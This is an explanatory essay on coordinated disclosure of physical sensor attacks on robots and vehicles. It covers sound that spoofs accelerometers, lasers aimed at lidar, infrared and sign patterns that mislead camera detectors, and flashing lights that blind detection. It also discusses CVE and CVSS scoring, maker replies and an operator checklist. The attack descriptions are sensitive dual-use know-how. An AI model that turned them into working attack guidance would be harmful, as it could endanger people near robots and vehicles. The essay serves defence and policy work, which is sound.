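On 14 March 2017, ICS-CERT published an alert about accelerometers that report false motion when someone plays sound at them. The first version did not credit anyone with finding the flaws, but Chemical Facility Security News linked the alert to a paper due at a conference the following month. The updated version, CISA's *MEMS Accelerometer Hardware Design Flaws (Update A)* (2017), credits Trippel and colleagues with reporting the flaws to ICS-CERT.

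ICS-CERT notified five makers and listed 20 sensor models in its alert: one from Bosch, five from STMicroelectronics, three from InvenSense, six from Analog Devices and five from Murata. All the makers except Murata had confirmed the flaws. Unlike a normal advisory, the alert came before any agreed remedy, because ICS-CERT was still asking the companies how they planned to respond.

The list covers models that "may be affected", and it seems to include all 20 that the researchers tested, even those that did not react to sound. Models missing from the list could also be affected. Analog Devices wrote that its own advice might also apply to its other accelerometers, including those inside larger motion-sensing units.

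The alert offered no patch. InvenSense advised companies that build critical devices to choose sensors with low sensitivity to vibration and to deal with sound in the design of the device. Bosch pointed customers to its instructions for soldering and mounting. Analog Devices recommended better mounting, damping material and filtering, and explained the physics. Sound mainly bends the circuit board, which then shakes the sensor with an acceleration of up to

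*a* = *Q* × *d* × (2π*f*)²

where *d* is how far the board bends, *f* is the frequency of the sound and *Q* is the amplification from the board's own resonance. The bending grows with roughly the fourth power of the distance between the mounting points, so halving that distance would reduce it to about a sixteenth.

Analog Devices also suggested that poor mounting of the researchers' test boards might have exaggerated the effect. Mounting clearly matters, because Trippel and colleagues found very different errors from the same accelerometer model in two phones. But even the smaller error would be serious for a robot that relies on the reading. The advice also leaves the companies that buy the sensors to pay for the remedy.

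### Why sensors fit software practice badly

A software update cannot replace an amplifier that overloads or a spring that resonates. EEJournal (2017) describes hardware changes a sensor maker could make, such as fitting an amplifier that handles stronger signals or putting a filter in front of it. Lowering the filter's cut-off frequency would block more of the false vibration but also narrow the range of real movements the sensor can measure.

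Raising the sensor's natural frequency *f*₀ also has a price. For a given acceleration *a*, the sensor's internal mass moves by

*x* = *a* / (2π*f*₀)²

so doubling the natural frequency leaves only a quarter of the movement to measure. A maker that does all this well still helps only future customers, unless someone replaces the sensors already in use. Randomised sampling could protect only some of those.

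Other hardware has the same problem. In 2017 the security company Quarkslab reported two flaws in NXP processor chips that, according to Chemical Facility Security News, software generally cannot correct. Sensors are unusual in that several companies' products can share a weakness because they use the same physics, even if they have no design or code in common.

### CVE numbers and severity scores

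Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a number, so that makers, customers and scanning software can refer to the same flaw. The accelerometer alert contains no CVE number, so a company that checks its parts list against the catalogue could miss the problem.

It is not obvious what a number should cover. A number for "accelerometers respond to sound" would apply to many untested products. A number for each sensor model would not reflect how the sensor is mounted. A number for each robot model would fit the remedy best, but would require testing every model. Numbers work better for a design choice that one maker can change, such as a lidar's predictable firing pattern or a fingerprint check that is too lenient.

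Severity scores have a different problem. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. CISA's *Advantech B+B SmartWorx MESR901* gives 9.8 to a login flaw in an industrial network device that an unskilled attacker could exploit remotely. Now take a laser attack that falsifies lidar data, is hard to carry out and needs no password. In CVSS version 3.1, its base score is

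6.42 × 0.56 + 8.22 × *V* × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85, rounded up to one decimal place

where *V* depends on how the attacker reaches the target. If the scorer counts a laser as "physical" access, *V* is 0.20 and the score is 4.2. If the scorer chooses "adjacent", which normally means a shared local network or short-range radio, *V* is 0.62 and the score is 5.3. Neither category really describes a laser 110 metres away.

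The score is also the same for a slow cleaning robot and a robotaxi, because the base formula measures harm to data, not to people. In *SoK*, erasing an object from the lidar data leads to a collision only if the lidar dominates sensor fusion, and a score for the lidar alone can't capture that. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) describes RVSS, a scoring system for robots that the security company helped develop in 2018 because CVSS left out safety and context. CVSS version 4.0, released in 2023, lets users record a risk of injury, but someone who knows the robot still has to assess it.

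The accelerometer flaw produced this kind of disagreement. A research executive at the security company Lookout said in Dark Reading's *Sound Waves Used to Hack Common Data Sensors* that the attack posed "no real-world risk", because devices don't usually use accelerometer data for anything dangerous. That is reasonable for a step counter but not for a drone that balances using its motion sensors. The alert's assessment is better because it makes the impact depend on the device and on whether the device checks the sensor's data.

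Some researchers have given up on CVE numbers even for ordinary flaws. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used an AI agent to find 38 network and software flaws in a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot, in about seven hours in total. They requested no CVE numbers, arguing that the system does little to get products fixed and mainly gives researchers credit. They also cite a backlog in 2024, when 93.4% of new CVE entries waited months for analysis in the US database. Their criticism is fair about makers, but they overlook owners, who can use a CVE number to learn that their robot has a flaw even if the maker does nothing.

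### What makers replied in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have also notified makers about several weaknesses in cameras. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes invisible infrared patterns that change how software reads a traffic sign. In *PaniCar* (2025), Feldman, Shams and colleagues found that flashing emergency lights can make software lose sight of a parked car. In footage from a Tesla's camera, one detector's confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.03. The table shows who was notified of these and other findings, and the replies the researchers reported.

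| Research | Who received notice | Reported reply |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared patterns on signs: *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* | Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony, OnSemi | None |
| Emergency lights: Feldman and colleagues | NHTSA, Tesla, an unnamed maker, five makers of driver-warning cameras | NHTSA and Tesla replied |
| Lasers aimed at lidar: Sato and colleagues | Self-driving companies that use lidar | None |
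| Patterns on traffic signs: Wang and colleagues | Makers of all four tested cars | None |
| Patterned umbrella: Xie and colleagues | Both drone makers | None |
| Network and software flaws: Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Three robot makers | One refused to take reports |

"None" means only that the paper reports no reply. The company may have answered after publication or fixed the problem without announcing it. Without an announcement, an owner cannot tell whether the problem was fixed.

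NHTSA told Feldman and colleagues that it knew some driver-assistance systems had responded badly to emergency lights. Tesla thanked them but said that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fall outside its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws. On a plain reading, that wording excludes stickers and projected light, and perhaps lasers. The researchers had used Tesla's camera but not its detection software, so they had not shown that a Tesla would fail to react.

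The infrared researchers had the same difficulty. They tested open models, so any of the five companies could fairly answer that nobody had shown its product to be vulnerable. An infrared filter would block the pattern but worsen the camera's night vision, so the researchers sent the companies a software defence that counts the shapes on a sign. It cut the attack's success rate to about 2% with a stationary camera and 25% from a moving car.

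Makers also neglect flaws they could patch, so the difficulty of changing hardware explains only part of their poor response. The exoskeleton's maker, Hypershell, told Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". In IOActive's 2017 research on robots, four of six makers replied, and two of them promised fixes that never came.

Manufacturers and researchers can cooperate, though. For *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, the study of malicious software inside lidars, the lidar maker Ouster supplied sensors, and its engineers helped modify the firmware in a closed test environment. The paper states that the researchers planted the weakness themselves and that it does not exist in Ouster's commercial products.

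### How much to publish

Full publication lets others check a result and test their own robots. Nagata and colleagues released the code for SLAMSpoof, which an operator could use to find vulnerable places on its routes. When researchers keep their code private, independent testing takes longer. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild one sign attack themselves, but their version closely resembled the picture in the original paper, so secrecy would not have stopped a capable attacker.

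The best argument against publishing attack instructions is that a sensor may stay in service for ten years without a fix, and the instructions would help attackers for all of that time. This concern is greatest for cheap attacks that anyone can copy, such as a printed pattern, and smaller for a laser attack that needs expensive equipment and expert skill.

Delaying disclosure gives the maker time to prepare a remedy, which works well if the remedy is a software update. A reader of Schneier on Security's *Acoustic Attack Against Accelerometers* (2017) pointed out that hardware takes much longer to design and distribute, so a delay mostly increases the number of affected devices. If a maker ships 50,000 sensors a month, a 90-day delay puts another 150,000 into products, and a redesign would probably still be unfinished. The counterargument is that immediate publication exposes existing owners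 before they have advice on how to protect themselves.

Researchers can also withhold only the most dangerous parts of their work. Ouster's modified firmware remains private, but the researchers released their detection code and data. *MirrorGuard* (2026), a defence against mirror attacks on lidar, publishes its settings and considers an attacker who knows them, but keeps the attack recordings private. Publishing the settings seems sensible, because a defence that works only while its settings are secret is weak.

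Withholding product names is harder to justify. Wang and colleagues did not name the cars they tested because they wanted to protect the companies, so owners of the model that missed a stop sign cannot find out that they have it. Keeping some technical details secret also protects very little. Analog Devices, for example, says it prints its accelerometers' resonant frequencies in their data sheets.

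It is not always clear who benefits from keeping a weakness secret. In *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own* (Magill, 2026), Alfred Chen, a leader of the umbrella research, called the discovery "a double-edged sword". The umbrella could hinder police who use drones to follow suspects, but it could also protect someone from a stalker's drone.

For most sensor weaknesses, two publication dates would work better than one. An early notice would name the affected models and describe the possible effects, the tested range and any temporary protection. Exact attack settings would go only to makers and testing laboratories until a fix exists or a set review date arrives. If a maker refuses to discuss the report, there is little reason to delay the early notice, because nobody is working on a fix.

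### A checklist for operators

1. Publish an address for security reports and say how soon someone will reply. Make sure that reports about light, sound and radio signals reach an engineer who understands sensors.
2. Promise in writing not to sue researchers or report them to the police if they act in good faith. The promise should cover physical attacks on robots they own or have permission to use, at closed sites, and exclude tests on public streets. It cannot bind prosecutors or suppliers, so ask suppliers to make the same promise. Nor can it authorise anyone to transmit false satellite signals, which requires permission from the radio regulator.
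3. Search saved sensor data for signs that someone has already used the weakness. If so, handle it as an event as well and check the legal reporting deadlines.
4. Repeat the test on a complete robot with current software, and record the distance, speed and conditions at which it works.
5. Tell the sensor's maker, after agreeing with the finder what to share. If several makers are involved, ask a government agency to coordinate.
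6. Reduce the danger while waiting for a remedy, for example by lowering speeds, avoiding certain crossings or no longer letting the affected sensor clear the robot to move on its own.
7. Agree with the finder on dates for the early notice and the full details, and on how to credit the work.
8. Notify customers who have to act before the public notice appears. Tell them which models and software versions are affected, what the robot might do, what to change now, and whether the remedy will be an update or a new part.
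9. Ask the finder or an independent laboratory to attack the repaired robot, including with variations on the original method.
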